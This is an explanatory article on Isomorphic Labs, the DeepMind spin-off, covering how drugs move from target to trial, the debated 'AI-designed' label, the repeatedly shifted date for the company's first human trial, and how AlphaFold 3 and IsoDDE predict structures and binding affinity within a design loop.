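# Isomorphic Labs and the first human trials of its AI-designed drugs

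## What did Isomorphic Labs say, and what do the terms mean?

Isomorphic Labs is a London company that uses artificial intelligence to design medicines. It grew out of DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet. In July 2025 Colin Murdoch, then its president, told the business magazine Fortune that the company would soon begin testing its drugs in people.

The interview appeared on 6 July 2025. Staff in the company's King's Cross office were already working with AI on cancer drugs, according to *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to 'solve all diseases' with AI* (Nolan, 2025). Murdoch called clinical trials "the next big milestone" and said that the company was hiring for them and "getting very close". The article doesn't give a date for a first trial or name a drug or type of cancer. While describing how the company runs its own projects, from spotting an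 unmet medical need through to human trials, Murdoch broke off to add, "we haven't got that yet". So nobody had taken an Isomorphic drug by July 2025. That was still true in early November 2026, when Max Jaderberg, Murdoch's successor, described the work as preclinical, according to *Isomorphic Labs valuation could hit $50bn in a $5bn funding round* (Dina, 2026).

Besides the claim about trials, Murdoch described hopes in the interview that went beyond what the company could do in 2025. Nolan writes that a drug sometimes has just a 10% chance of success once trials begin. Murdoch wanted to improve on that until researchers could be entirely confident that a drug would work before they tested it. "One day", he said, someone might name a disease, click a button and get the design of a drug for it.

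The hiring, at least, is publicly documented. A few weeks before the interview, Isomorphic Labs (2025) announced a new office in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the appointment of Ben Wolf, a physician, as chief medical officer. Wolf had held the same post at Relay Therapeutics, where he led the clinical trials, according to a conversation with him on Isomorphic Labs' website. His trial experience would be of little use to a firm that only designed molecules.

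The trials would be a first only for Isomorphic. For several years, other firms have been giving people drugs that they call AI-designed, and one of these, a lung drug named rentosertib, entered the last stage of testing in September 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's web page *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

### The company

Before Isomorphic was a company, "it was an idea at DeepMind", Murdoch said in an interview with Isomorphic Labs (2024). DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, had persuaded Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, that AI could do useful work in biology. Hassabis announced the company on 1 November 2021 in a post for Isomorphic Labs (2021). Its name comes from his conjecture in that post that biology and information science may share an underlying structure, so that one maps onto the other (mathematicians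 call such a mapping an isomorphism). Isomorphic was a commercial venture from the start, and Hassabis was to lead it only "in its initial phase", as Kahn reported in *DeepMind spins out new Alphabet company focused on drug discovery* (2021). Five years later he still runs both companies.

Alphabet founded Isomorphic and keeps investing in it, but the size of its stake is less clear than press reports suggest. Wollman called the company "Alphabet Inc.-owned" in *Alphabet's AI drug unit Isomorphic Labs raises $600 mn from OpenAI backer*, a report on its first outside funding in March 2025. Alphabet's annual report for 2025 lists Isomorphic among its "Other Bets", a group of independently run businesses that also includes the driverless-taxi firm Waymo. Isomorphic has since sold more shares to outsiders. The May 2026 funding release (Isomorphic Labs, 2026) and the November release (Isomorphic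 Labs, 2026) both list Alphabet among the investors, but neither gives the size of its holding or makes clear whether it still owns most of the shares.

Isomorphic designs molecules for established drug companies, including Novartis and Eli Lilly, and runs its own projects in cancer and immune disease. Nolan reports that the company aims to license its own drugs out after early-stage trials. Under that plan, Isomorphic would have to organise the first human studies itself, and whoever bought the rights would pay for the large late-stage trials. Either Isomorphic or a partner could run the first trial of a molecule that Isomorphic designed. Murdoch's "we haven't got that yet" referred to the company's own projects. Beaney reported in *Isomorphic Labs prepares to launch trials for AI-designed drugs* (2025) that, of those projects, the cancer drugs were to enter trials first.

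### How a drug gets from an idea to a patient

A drug project starts with a target, the molecule in the body that the drug should act on, which is usually a protein. For an imaginary lung cancer pill, the target is an enzyme that a mutation has stuck in the "on" position, so that cells keep dividing when they should stop. Choosing this target is a bet that the tumour needs the enzyme to grow. If it doesn't, even a perfect drug against the enzyme will fail.

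The team then settles what sort of drug to make. A small molecule is a compound that chemists can synthesise, in most cases small enough for patients to take it as a pill and for it to slip inside cells. A biologic, such as an antibody, is a far larger drug that living cells produce. Patients usually receive it by injection, and it mostly reaches targets on the surface of cells or outside them. The imaginary enzyme sits inside the cell, so the team wants a small molecule. (Isomorphic intends to work on both. Hassabis said in November 2026 that new funding would take it beyond small molecules, according to Dina (2026), in *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks*.)

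The next step is to find a first active molecule, or "hit". A molecule that binds to a protein is called a ligand of that protein, and the traditional way to find one is to test a large collection of compounds against the enzyme and see which ones bind. These collections hold between 100,000 and a billion compounds, and testing a whole collection takes months or years, according to 新智元's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙，制药业迎“iPhone时刻* (2026), a Chinese article that is openly promotional about Isomorphic but describes the older method in familiar terms. It puts the number of possible drug-like small molecules at around 10⁶⁰, so even a billion compounds is a tiny fraction of them.

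A hit is nearly always a poor drug, most obviously because it binds too weakly to its target. Binding affinity is the strength of that binding. Chemists often express it as the dissociation constant, Kd, the concentration of free drug at which half of the target molecules have a drug molecule attached. A lower Kd means tighter binding. Suppose the hit has a Kd of 10 micromolar, and the patient's cells contain the drug at 10 nanomolar, a thousand times less. Then only about one molecule of the target enzyme in a thousand is occupied at any moment, and the drug has little effect on the tumour. If chemists can lower the Kd to 1 nanomolar, the same concentration of drug occupies ten enzyme molecules out of eleven.

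Chemists do this through optimisation, which takes years. They alter the hit a few atoms at a time, make the new version, test it and repeat. Affinity is only one of the properties they check. The human body has some 500 enzymes of the same broad family, many with a similar pocket where a drug can bind, and a molecule that blocks the wrong ones may poison the patient. It must also dissolve, pass through cell membranes and survive the liver for long enough to act. A change that improves one of these properties often worsens another. Isomorphic Labs makes a related point on its home page, conceding that "a structure prediction is not a medicine". Knowing a protein's shape leaves most of these questions open.

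At the end, the team picks one molecule, the drug candidate, and stops redesigning it. In preclinical testing, researchers then use laboratory and animal studies to find out which organs the candidate harms, at what dose, and how long it stays in the body. This commonly takes a year or more, and some candidates go no further. If the results are good enough, the company sends them to a regulator with a plan for the first study in people. This trial application is called an IND in the United States and a CTA in Britain and Europe. In the United States, the company may begin the study after 30 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objects.

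Only then does a person take the drug. Human testing normally runs through three phases, and AIAIAI.FYI reproduces the FDA's general figures for them.

| Phase | Purpose | People | Usual length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety and dose | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Signs of benefit, side effects | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
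| 3 | Benefit against a comparison, safety at scale | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | About 25% to 30% |

Multiplying the rates in the last column gives six or seven drugs getting through Phase 3 for every hundred that enter Phase 1, slightly below the 10% in Nolan's article. The phases add up to between two and seven years, not counting gaps between trials or the regulator's final review. Getting from target to approval often takes about ten years.

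Phase 1 trials of most drugs start with healthy volunteers, but many cancer drugs are too toxic for that, which matters for Isomorphic. The first people to take the imaginary pill would probably be patients whose earlier treatments had stopped working. Doctors might see a few tumours shrink, but they could not conclude much from that with so few patients and usually no comparison group.

Murdoch's "very close" referred to the start of Phase 1, with most of the human testing still ahead. The company uses its AI mainly before then, to find and optimise the molecule. According to Dina, Jaderberg has written that the company's design software can search for new molecules in days. If so, it greatly shortens the slow early search, but the imaginary pill would still have to go through animal studies and three rounds of trials, and the software doesn't change how long patients in a Phase 3 trial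 take to get better or worse.

People in the industry use "preclinical" loosely for everything that happens before a human trial. When Jaderberg said in November 2026 that the work was in preclinical stages, he could have meant that projects were still looking for a hit or that a candidate was well into animal studies, and those two points may be years apart.

### What makes a drug "AI-designed"

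There is no agreed threshold for calling a drug AI-designed. Beaney cites a count by the data company GlobalData of more than 3,000 drugs "developed or repurposed using AI", most of them in early development. Repurposing means trying an existing drug on a new disease, which doesn't involve designing a molecule. Such a broad count is a useful measure of how widely companies use the software, but it provides very little evidence about whether the software can invent medicines.

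A company can call a drug AI-designed if researchers used AI at any of several stages. They may use it to choose the target, by searching biological data for proteins that seem to drive a disease. They may have a generative model propose new molecules, or they may design the molecules themselves and use a model only to rank them, so that the laboratory makes the most promising ones first. A drug's success is evidence for different things depending on how they used AI. If AI chose the target and the drug works, AI has helped to discover something about the disease. If the target was already well established, success shows at most that AI helped to make a good molecule for it.

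Three of the drugs on AIAIAI.FYI's list show how much AI's role varies. Rentosertib has the strongest claim to being an AI drug, because the paper on its Phase 2a trial credits generative AI with both the target and the molecule. GB-0895 is an antibody for severe asthma, and its maker, Generate Biomedicines, says that it "optimized" the drug with AI to bind more tightly and last longer in the body. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is harder to classify. Nimbus Therapeutics found it by using physics simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds against a known target. It is also the furthest along, with an FDA decision due in early 2027, so it is the most likely to be hailed as the first approved AI drug. Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, has said that this is "not the term I would use" for a compound from 2020. Companies mostly have a commercial interest in accepting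 the label, so his reluctance is more persuasive than the usual enthusiasm.

Isomorphic's claim of AI design applies to the molecule. Murdoch told Nolan that "we identify an unmet need" and then start a design project, which suggests that people decide what to work on. Once a project is running, the company uses both predictive and generative models. Some of the predictive models estimate how tightly a compound will bind, which helps chemists decide what is worth making and testing, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). The generative models propose structures. Murdoch described people "collaborating with AI", and Nolan's article uses both "AI-assisted" and "AI-designed".

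It is reasonable to call a drug AI-designed if AI models largely proposed or optimised its molecule. By their makers' accounts, rentosertib and GB-0895 meet this definition. Repurposed drugs do not, and zasocitinib is arguable. Isomorphic's first drug would probably qualify, but outsiders will be able to check only if the company publishes which versions of the molecule came from a model, which came from a chemist, and how many the laboratory had to make before one was good enough.

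## When was the first trial due, and has it begun?

Demis Hassabis first said Isomorphic's first trial would begin by the end of 2025, then by the end of 2026. No trial had begun by the first date, and by early December 2026 there was still no public report of one under way. Hassabis says he misspoke about 2025 and never had human trials in mind for that year; if so, the company has not yet missed a date.

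| When | Who | Date given for the first trial |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Hassabis, chief executive | End of 2025 |
| July 2025 | Colin Murdoch, then president | None, but "very close" |
| September 2025 | Hassabis | Declined to give one |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | End of 2026 |
| May 2026 | Isomorphic Labs | End of 2026 |
| Early November 2026 | Max Jaderberg, president | None; work still preclinical |
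| Mid-November 2026 | Hassabis | Declined to update the target |

### How the date moved

Hassabis gave the first target on 21 January 2025, during a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He said that before the year was out Isomorphic would "hopefully" be running clinical trials of drugs designed with AI, and added, "That's the plan" (Bloomberg, *DeepMind’s Hassabis Sees AI-Designed Drug Trials This Year*, 2025). He gave the Financial Times the same target in an interview that month, according to Sifted, a news site that covers European start-ups.

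In July, Murdoch told Fortune that the next milestone was clinical trials, "starting to put these things into human beings". He didn't mention the end of the year. But it was less than six months away, so anyone who remembered Davos could reasonably have taken "very close" as a sign that the plan still held.

By September Hassabis was more guarded. He told Bloomberg Television that Isomorphic had the "first few proof points" for moving drugs into trials but declined to give a timeline, according to Asianet Newsable (2025). He did say that he wanted drug discovery in general to take months instead of years, and that he thought this was possible within "the next couple of years", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months* (2025).

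The company changed presidents just as the first deadline ran out. On 26 November 2025, Isomorphic Labs (2025) announced that Murdoch would step down and that Jaderberg, its chief AI officer and a founding member of the team, would replace him on 1 January 2026. The company credited Murdoch with "a successful tenure" and kept him on as an adviser. He had also been serving as Google DeepMind's chief business officer, so he may have left for ordinary reasons, and any link between his departure and the missed date would be a guess.

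Hassabis named a second target at Davos on 20 January 2026, almost exactly a year after the first, saying he now expected the first clinical trials by the end of 2026. Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) treated this as a postponement. Three weeks later, Jaderberg told Endpoints News, a biotech trade publication, that there were no delays and that the company was "pushing really hard toward the clinic". His denial can be true only if Isomorphic had never planned to reach human trials in 2025.

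Biswas reported for Reuters, in *Google-Spinoff Isomorphic Raises $2.1 Billion to Scale AI-driven Drug Discovery*, that the new target still stood in May 2026, when the company announced its second round of outside funding. Jaderberg said in the funding release from Isomorphic Labs (2026) that the design software had already proved its worth by "identifying viable candidates with unprecedented speed", but he didn't say how far any of them had got in safety testing. In an interview published by Fortune (2026) later that month, Hassabis declined to offer a timeline for trials and said only that "a bunch of our programs" were in preclinical work.

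### Did Hassabis misspeak?

Hassabis told Bloomberg in May 2026 that he "misspoke" when he set the 2025 deadline, according to Quartz. He said he had been referring to preclinical trials, which the company had since begun. He declined to name the drug or the disease.

He had already given Endpoints News a version of this explanation, which appeared in its February article. In that version, he said he meant the point when Isomorphic would select its first preclinical drug candidate, which comes slightly earlier, just before preclinical testing. Both outlets paraphrased him, so the difference may come from the reporters.

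His account is fairly plausible. "Clinical" and "preclinical" differ by one prefix, and he was speaking live on a panel that covered much else besides drugs. He also hedged, saying both "I think" and "hopefully" in the longer quotation in *AI designed drugs in trials this year, says Google DeepMind chief*, a news item from the Society of Chemical Industry. His sentence still makes sense with "preclinical" in it, although people in the industry would more naturally say "preclinical studies" than "preclinical trials".

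The later timetable also fits a plan to choose the first candidate by the end of 2025. If Isomorphic planned to do that, and a year or more of preclinical testing had to follow, a human trial could start around the end of 2026 at the earliest, which is the date Hassabis gave in January 2026. The company also didn't seem close to treating patients when he first spoke. It didn't announce the appointment of its chief medical officer, Ben Wolf, until the middle of 2025, and giving a first dose by that December would have been very fast.

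Murdoch's interview is the main difficulty with the idea that the plan for 2025 was only to choose a candidate. If it was, Murdoch, as the company's president, should have known in July of that year that human trials were about a year and a half away. Yet he told a journalist that they were "very close", and he can't have confused clinical with preclinical work, because he spelled out that he meant putting drugs into human beings. Eighteen months may well feel close to people used to ten-year projects, and a company has to hire its clinical staff long before the first patient arrives. Still, "very close" more naturally describes a trial due in months.

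The Financial Times interview also counts against him. A slip of the tongue could explain one sentence on one panel, but it is less convincing if he gave the same target twice in a month. Sifted paraphrases the interview instead of quoting it, which weakens this point. Hassabis may have said something looser, for instance that the company would have its first drug by the end of the year, which would fit either reading.

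It is also unclear when Hassabis corrected himself. Bloomberg's headline about trials "this year" was hard to miss, and reporters kept repeating the target. Sifted did so in March 2025, and Asianet Newsable noted that September that Isomorphic had yet to begin the trials it had promised for that year. Neither mentions a correction. The earliest mention of one is in the Endpoints article from February 2026, after the deadline had passed. Endpoints says that Hassabis had given the explanation "previously" but doesn't date the conversation, so he may have corrected himself sooner. His account is much more credible if he did so in 2025, before he knew that the company would miss the date.

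It seems more likely that in January 2025 Hassabis did mean human trials, and that the plan then slipped by about a year. Murdoch's remark is hard to reconcile with any other plan. But the evidence is far from conclusive, and a third possibility is that Hassabis, whose background is in AI and neuroscience, was not being careful about which stage he meant. His exact words to the Financial Times would help decide the question, and an internal schedule from early 2025 would settle it.

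A one-year delay is common in drug development and is very weak evidence about whether the molecules are any good. A team may find that its best compound harms the liver in animals and look for another, which is better for patients. The delay matters mainly for judging how much to trust the next date. If the 2025 target was genuine, Isomorphic's leaders underestimated the time needed after the design stage by at least a year, and they may be underestimating it again.

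### What Hassabis said in November 2026

At a Bloomberg conference in London on 2 November 2026, Jaderberg described the drug work as preclinical and said that the company was in its "first innings", according to Dina. Dina also quotes him as saying, "Our preclinical data is helping us to gear up for clinical developments." Murdoch had also described the company as getting ready for trials sixteen months earlier, when he said that it was "staffing up".

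Two weeks later, on 17 November, Isomorphic announced a further $5 billion of funding, and Bloomberg asked Hassabis about the end-of-2026 target. He would not give an updated one. Dina reports that he said the company was on track with its regulatory submissions and would have more to announce in 2027. Isomorphic's release that day contains no date either. In it, the company described its preclinical results as "setting the stage for clinical entry", and Hassabis spoke of driving its first programmes "towards clinical trials". Jensen (2026), in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*, was also cautious, writing that the money would help as the company "attempts to ultimately move" from developing AI models to bringing medicines to the clinic.

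Hassabis's answer commits the company to less than it may seem to. "On track" means on schedule, but the schedule is private. If Isomorphic had moved its planned filing from October 2026 to June 2027, it could still call itself on track against the new plan. He didn't say whether the company had filed anything yet, with which regulator or for which drug. "Regulatory submissions" most naturally means trial applications, but it could also cover earlier paperwork, since companies often send a regulator their plans and ask for advice before they apply. (All this puts a lot of weight on a few words that reached the public through two sets of reporters, and Hassabis may have been more specific in conversation.)

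The promise of news in 2027 is even vaguer, because Hassabis didn't say that a trial would start that year. Isomorphic could keep the promise by giving a drug to a first patient, naming a candidate, or announcing that a regulator has cleared a trial.

His answer makes it reasonable to believe that Isomorphic is preparing an application for at least one drug, or has already sent one. That would be real progress since January 2025. He gave the answer on the day that investors put in $5 billion, and it would have been misleading if a failed animal study had just stopped the company from filing.

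The first trial will probably not start by the end of 2026. Hassabis had an easy chance to repeat that target six weeks before it fell due and didn't, though a company with an application under review might well prefer to say nothing until it had an answer. Because of the FDA's 30-day wait, a company that files in the United States after 1 December can't begin a trial until the new year. Hospitals also have to approve the study and sign contracts, and doctors have to find patients who qualify, which may take weeks or months for a cancer trial. Isomorphic could meet its target only if it had applied by about the start of December or chose a country with a quicker procedure.

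### How outsiders would find out

An application could already exist without the public knowing. The FDA does not disclose an application unless the company has already made it public. Some companies issue a press release when they file, others when the regulator gives permission, and others only after the first patient has had a dose. If Isomorphic announces a "clinical" milestone in 2027, it will be worth checking which of these it means, because the word has already caused confusion.

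Before Isomorphic announces a trial, the first firm evidence of it may be an entry in a public registry such as the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov. Companies usually list their studies in such a registry before they recruit patients. An entry names the organisation responsible, the drug (often only by a code), the disease and the planned number of participants. American law doesn't require companies to register Phase 1 trials, but most do, partly because leading medical journals won't publish the results of unregistered trials, and partly because cancer patients and their doctors use the registry to look for studies.

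If a partner such as Novartis or Eli Lilly runs the first human trial of an Isomorphic-designed molecule, the trial's registry entry will normally list the partner as the sponsor and might not mention Isomorphic. Isomorphic added another such partner in late November 2026, when the American drug company MSD agreed to combine its data with Isomorphic's design software for cancer research, according to Robinson (2026), in *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery*. That agreement is for research, so any resulting drug is unlikely to be the first to reach patients.

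## How does the company's AI design a drug?

Isomorphic Labs designs drugs by running AI models in a loop. Generative models propose molecules, predictive models estimate how each one would behave, and the software alters the best molecules for the next round. Chemists then choose a few to make and test.

The company calls the whole system the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine, or IsoDDE, and has published little about how it works. It has been much more open about AlphaFold 3, which it built with Google DeepMind in 2024. IsoDDE has since surpassed AlphaFold 3, but the older model is still the best way to understand how a computer can predict where a drug will bind to a protein.

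### From AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids, and in 2020 its predictions for many proteins were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. Much of its evidence comes from lining up the protein's sequence with those of related proteins in other species, which the program finds in databases. If two positions tend to change together as proteins evolve (for example, one amino acid gets bulkier whenever the other gets smaller), they probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network, trained on well over 100,000 structures that scientists had measured, turns these clues into a three-dimensional shape.

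AlphaFold 2 could not include a drug in its predictions. Adrian Stecuła, who leads a machine-learning group at Isomorphic, says in IEEE Spectrum's *How a Google DeepMind Spin Off Hunts Hidden Drug Targets* that "proteins don't exist in a vacuum". They bind to small molecules, DNA, RNA and one another. AlphaFold 3 predicts the shape of all of these together.

Suppose a chemist wants to see how a possible drug would sit in the imaginary lung cancer enzyme. The chemist enters the enzyme's sequence as a string of letters and the drug as a line of text that lists its atoms and bonds. (Aspirin is CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O.) The chemist doesn't have to specify where the pocket is. The program divides the input into units called tokens. Each amino acid becomes one token, because there are only 20 standard kinds and the kind determines which atoms are present. A drug can be almost any arrangement of atoms,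 so each of its non-hydrogen atoms gets its own token. Max Jaderberg, now Isomorphic's president, said the team tried "a whole bunch of different stuff" before it settled on this scheme for small molecules. He was speaking in *The Quest to ‘Solve All Diseases’ with AI*, a 2025 podcast from Sequoia Capital, which later invested in the company.

Next, the program builds a table of how the tokens relate to one another. If the enzyme has 300 amino acids and the drug has 30 atoms, there are 330 tokens and about 109,000 cells in the table, one for each ordered pair. Each cell contains 128 numbers, which at first encode rough information, such as which drug atoms share a bond and which amino acids seem to have evolved together. A network called the Pairformer then revises the whole table 48 times. Air Street Press' *From move 37 to drug design*, an investor's write-up of a talk by Jaderberg, contrasts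 this two-dimensional table with the sequences that language models process.

If a drug atom is close to one amino acid, and that amino acid is close to another, the atom can't be far from the second. The revisions rely on this geometry, so the Pairformer updates each cell using the cells that link that cell's two tokens to each of the other tokens. Its designers built in this pattern of comparison, but the network learned from examples how to use the results. By the end, the table holds a lot of information about which parts should touch, though no atom has a position yet.

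The positions come from a diffusion model, the same general technique that many image generators use. To train it, engineers shifted the atoms in measured structures by random amounts and had the network estimate their original positions. The network learns local chemistry, such as bond lengths, from small shifts, and learns how whole molecules fit together from large ones. To make a prediction, the program scatters the atoms at random. The network then uses the table to estimate where they belong, and the program moves them part of the way. It repeats this about 200 times until the atoms settle into a structure. Jaderberg told Sequoia Capital that the change to diffusion was "a massive step change", especially for small molecules with proteins.

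Each run starts from a different random scatter, so the results vary. A diffusion model can also produce a neat-looking structure for a stretch of protein that has no fixed shape. AlphaFold 3 therefore gives confidence scores. A separate part of the network rates the likely accuracy of each atom's position from 0 to 100, where higher is better. It also estimates the error in the distances between parts of the structure. The program uses these scores to rank its runs.

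The confidence score estimates whether the atoms are in the right places, assuming that the molecules bind, but it is easy to misread as a measure of binding. If a chemist enters a compound that doesn't bind to the enzyme, AlphaFold 3 will usually place it in a pocket anyway.

Including the drug in the prediction matters because many proteins change shape when a drug binds. Isomorphic Labs' *Rational drug design with AlphaFold 3* describes a case in which the model found the same pocket as a published laboratory study and predicted the positions of the study's compounds almost exactly. When the company ran the model on the protein alone, it predicted a flat, open surface in the same region. A chemist working from that prediction could easily have ruled out the region as a place for a drug to bind.

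Measuring a structure in the laboratory means growing a crystal of the protein with the drug inside. This takes six months "if you're lucky", Jaderberg said, and yields the structure of one design. With AlphaFold 3, Isomorphic's chemists could change a molecule in a web browser and see how the new version would fit the protein.

### What a structure leaves out

A structure can show that the pocket has room for one more atom, but it doesn't directly show how much more tightly the drug would bind with that atom added, or whether binding would stop the enzyme from working. It also doesn't settle the other properties that chemists have to check, including unwanted binding to other proteins, which Jaderberg called "the major cause of toxicity".

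In 2025, Jaderberg estimated that drug design would need "half a dozen AlphaFolds", each predicting a different property about as well as an experiment could. He said Isomorphic had been working on these problems from the start. He also wanted each model to be general, so that it would work on a new protein without retraining. In many older drug projects, chemists trained a small model on the data for one target and had to start again for the next. A general model can be useful at the start of a project, before there are any data, and can in principle also check a drug against the proteins it should avoid.

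AlphaFold 3 was less accurate for proteins and drugs unlike those in its training data. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs introduced IsoDDE, which it says handles these unfamiliar cases much better and can also predict how strongly a drug binds to its target, find pockets on a protein where a drug could bind, and model how antibodies attach to their targets (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

### Predicting how tightly a drug binds

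Where chemists use Kd, physicists usually work with the free energy of binding, ΔG, which is the energy balance between the bound and the separate states. The two are related by

ΔG = RT ln Kd

where R is the gas constant, T is the temperature in kelvin, ln is the natural logarithm and Kd is in moles per litre. At 298 K, which is 25 °C, RT is about 0.59 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol). A more negative ΔG means tighter binding.

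| Kd | ΔG at 298 K |
|---|---|
| 10 micromolar | −6.8 kcal/mol |
| 1 micromolar | −8.2 kcal/mol |
| 10 nanomolar | −10.9 kcal/mol |
| 1 nanomolar | −12.3 kcal/mol |

Binding that is a hundred times tighter, with a Kd of 10 nanomolar instead of 1 micromolar, changes ΔG by only 2.7 kcal/mol, so small errors in energy produce large errors in affinity. An error of 1 kcal/mol changes the predicted Kd by a factor of about five, so a drug with a true Kd of 10 nanomolar could be predicted to have one of 54 or 2 nanomolar. Many of the changes chemists make to a molecule alter its affinity less than fivefold.

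The binding energy is hard to calculate this accurately because it is a small difference between large gains and losses. A drug in water is already surrounded by molecules that attract it. To bind, it has to break those contacts and form new ones in the pocket, and water has to leave the pocket.

The standard way to calculate the result from physics is free energy perturbation, or FEP, which chemists mostly use to compare two similar molecules. Suppose molecule B is molecule A with a chlorine atom in place of a hydrogen. Simulating each one as it enters and leaves the pocket would take far too long, since a tightly bound drug may stay there for minutes or hours, and an ordinary simulation covers a tiny fraction of a second. In FEP, the computer gradually turns A into B instead. No such change could happen in nature, and chemists call it "alchemical". The computer makes the change once in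 the pocket and once in plain water, and works out the free energy of each:

ΔG(B binds) − ΔG(A binds) = ΔG(A becomes B in the pocket) − ΔG(A becomes B in water)

This works because a difference in free energy depends only on the start and end states, so the route between them need not be physically realistic. If changing A into B raises the free energy by 3.0 kcal/mol in water and by 1.6 in the pocket, then B binds more tightly than A by 1.4 kcal/mol, or about tenfold.

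FEP needs a lot of computing. A typical calculation might split the change into 12 stages and simulate each for 5 nanoseconds, both in the pocket and in water. The computer recalculates the forces on tens of thousands of atoms every 2 femtoseconds (millionths of a nanosecond). Comparing one pair of molecules therefore takes 60 million rounds of calculation, which is hours of work for a fast graphics processor. A team can do this for hundreds of compounds, but not for a billion. FEP also needs a good starting structure, usually from a crystal, and its results can be wrong if the protein changes shape too slowly for the simulation to capture. In favourable cases its typical error is around 1 kcal/mol.

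A learned model trains on affinities that laboratories have already measured, then estimates the affinity of a new molecule without running a simulation. According to Isomorphic Labs, IsoDDE can do this more accurately than FEP on public tests, in a fraction of the time and without a crystal structure. The company hasn't explained how, but a published model called Boltz-2, from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the drug company Recursion, shows one way it can work. Boltz-2 has a structure predictor much like AlphaFold 3, with an extra network that estimates affinity from the table of relations. If IsoDDE is as accurate as FEP, its speed matters more than any small gain in accuracy, because chemists could use good affinity estimates to search for molecules as well as to check the final few.

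### Finding pockets and modelling antibodies

Some proteins are hard to drug because nobody knows where on them a drug could bind. Researchers can find out by soaking crystals of the protein in very small molecules and using X-rays to see where the molecules stick, but this is slow and expensive. IsoDDE looks for binding sites using only the protein's sequence, and takes seconds, according to Isomorphic Labs.

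The company's main example is cereblon, a protein that helps cells tag damaged proteins for disposal. For about 15 years, researchers believed it had one main site for drugs to target, the pocket where thalidomide binds. In 2026, Dippon and colleagues found a second in laboratory experiments, well away from the first. This pocket is cryptic, meaning it stays closed until a ligand (a molecule that binds to the protein) opens it. Isomorphic ran its model, IsoDDE, on cereblon's sequence, and the model identified both sites. When the company also entered the ligands, the model placed each in the correct pocket and orientation.

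This is impressive because a cryptic pocket is invisible in an empty structure. But researchers had already found this pocket, and Isomorphic chose which example to publicise. The cereblon result is therefore weak evidence about how often the model marks pockets that aren't there, which a chemist would need to know before spending months on one. A drug also has to do something useful in the pocket, and molecules can sit in some pockets without affecting the protein's work.

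An antibody binds its target with six loops at the tip of each arm, and the shape of one of them, CDR-H3, is especially hard to predict because it varies so much from one antibody to the next. There is also no record of the antibody and its target evolving together, as there is for the two halves of an ancient protein complex, because the body makes a new antibody within weeks of encountering its target. Users of AlphaFold 3 partly made up for this by running it up to a thousand times and keeping the prediction with the highest confidence.

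Isomorphic reports a large improvement over AlphaFold 3 in predictions for antibodies, including the difficult loop. The company will need this to design biologics as well as pills, because researchers have little basis for improving an antibody on a computer if they can't predict how it binds to its target.

### The design loop

Jaderberg pointed out in his Sequoia Capital interview that even a perfect predictor would not be enough to design a drug, because no computer could check all of the roughly 10⁶⁰ possible molecules. So the software has to search selectively. Isomorphic Labs' *An engine built for the scale of the problem* describes how IsoDDE generates designs, predicts their properties and refines them, after which scientists decide what to make.

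For the imaginary lung cancer pill, the chemists would start by writing a target profile, a list of what the finished drug must do. It might have to bind the mutated enzyme with a Kd below 10 nanomolar, bind the healthy version at least a hundred times more weakly, dissolve well enough to work as a pill, and survive in the liver for several hours. A generative model then proposes thousands of molecules, and the predictive models estimate the properties of each one. The software scores the results against the profile, discards most of the molecules and makes variations on the rest. After many rounds, the chemists pick perhaps a few dozen to make. The team tests these in the laboratory to see which predictions were right, then repeats the process using the results.

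Scoring is hard because the properties conflict. Suppose one molecule binds at 1 nanomolar but barely dissolves, and another binds more weakly, at 5 nanomolar, but dissolves well. It makes sense to keep both, since each is better in one way. A third that binds at 8 nanomolar and dissolves less well than the second can be discarded, because the second is better in both ways. Engineers call the set of molecules that no other molecule beats on every property the Pareto frontier, and the software tries to find molecules that improve on it.

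Researchers elsewhere have described loops of this kind in more detail. In *Large Language Model Agent for Modular Task Execution in Drug Discovery* (2025), a language model ran the early steps of a project against BCL-2, a protein involved in leukaemia. It looked up the protein, generated a varied set of starting molecules, and predicted 67 properties related to how the body absorbs, breaks down and tolerates a drug. It then used the predictions to guide two rounds of changes to the molecules. The system appears much simpler than IsoDDE, but it follows a similar sequence of steps.

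A search that picks the highest-scoring molecules will also pick ones whose scores are too high by mistake. If a million molecules all bound equally well, and a predictor had a typical random error of 1 kcal/mol, the top-scoring molecule would seem to bind more than three thousand times as tightly as it really does. Real errors are less regular, but the effect gets worse as the search gets larger. A company that searches as widely as Isomorphic says it does therefore needs very accurate predictors, and it still has to make the molecules and test them in the laboratory to find out which scores were right.

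Isomorphic expects to make fewer molecules over time. Isomorphic Labs' *Using bespoke AI models to power drug design* describes this as the main way better models speed up the route to a drug candidate. In 2025 the company had no laboratories of its own and worked with other firms to generate its data, Jaderberg told Sequoia Capital.

### Target D

In an essay for the company's fifth anniversary in autumn 2026, Jaderberg gave an example of the loop involving a protein he called Target D. 新智元's enthusiastic Chinese retelling describes the case in some detail.

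A drug designer told the software which protein the molecule should act on and in what way, how selective it should be, how well it should dissolve and how easily it should enter cells. A "design agent", a program that chooses its own next steps, then spent two to four days searching for molecules. It searched widely at first, trying unfamiliar chemical skeletons, then focused on refining molecules in promising regions. Computer scientists call the first approach exploring and the second exploiting. An agent has to balance them because it may miss the best molecules if it narrows its search too soon, and it wastes time on poor ones if it never does.

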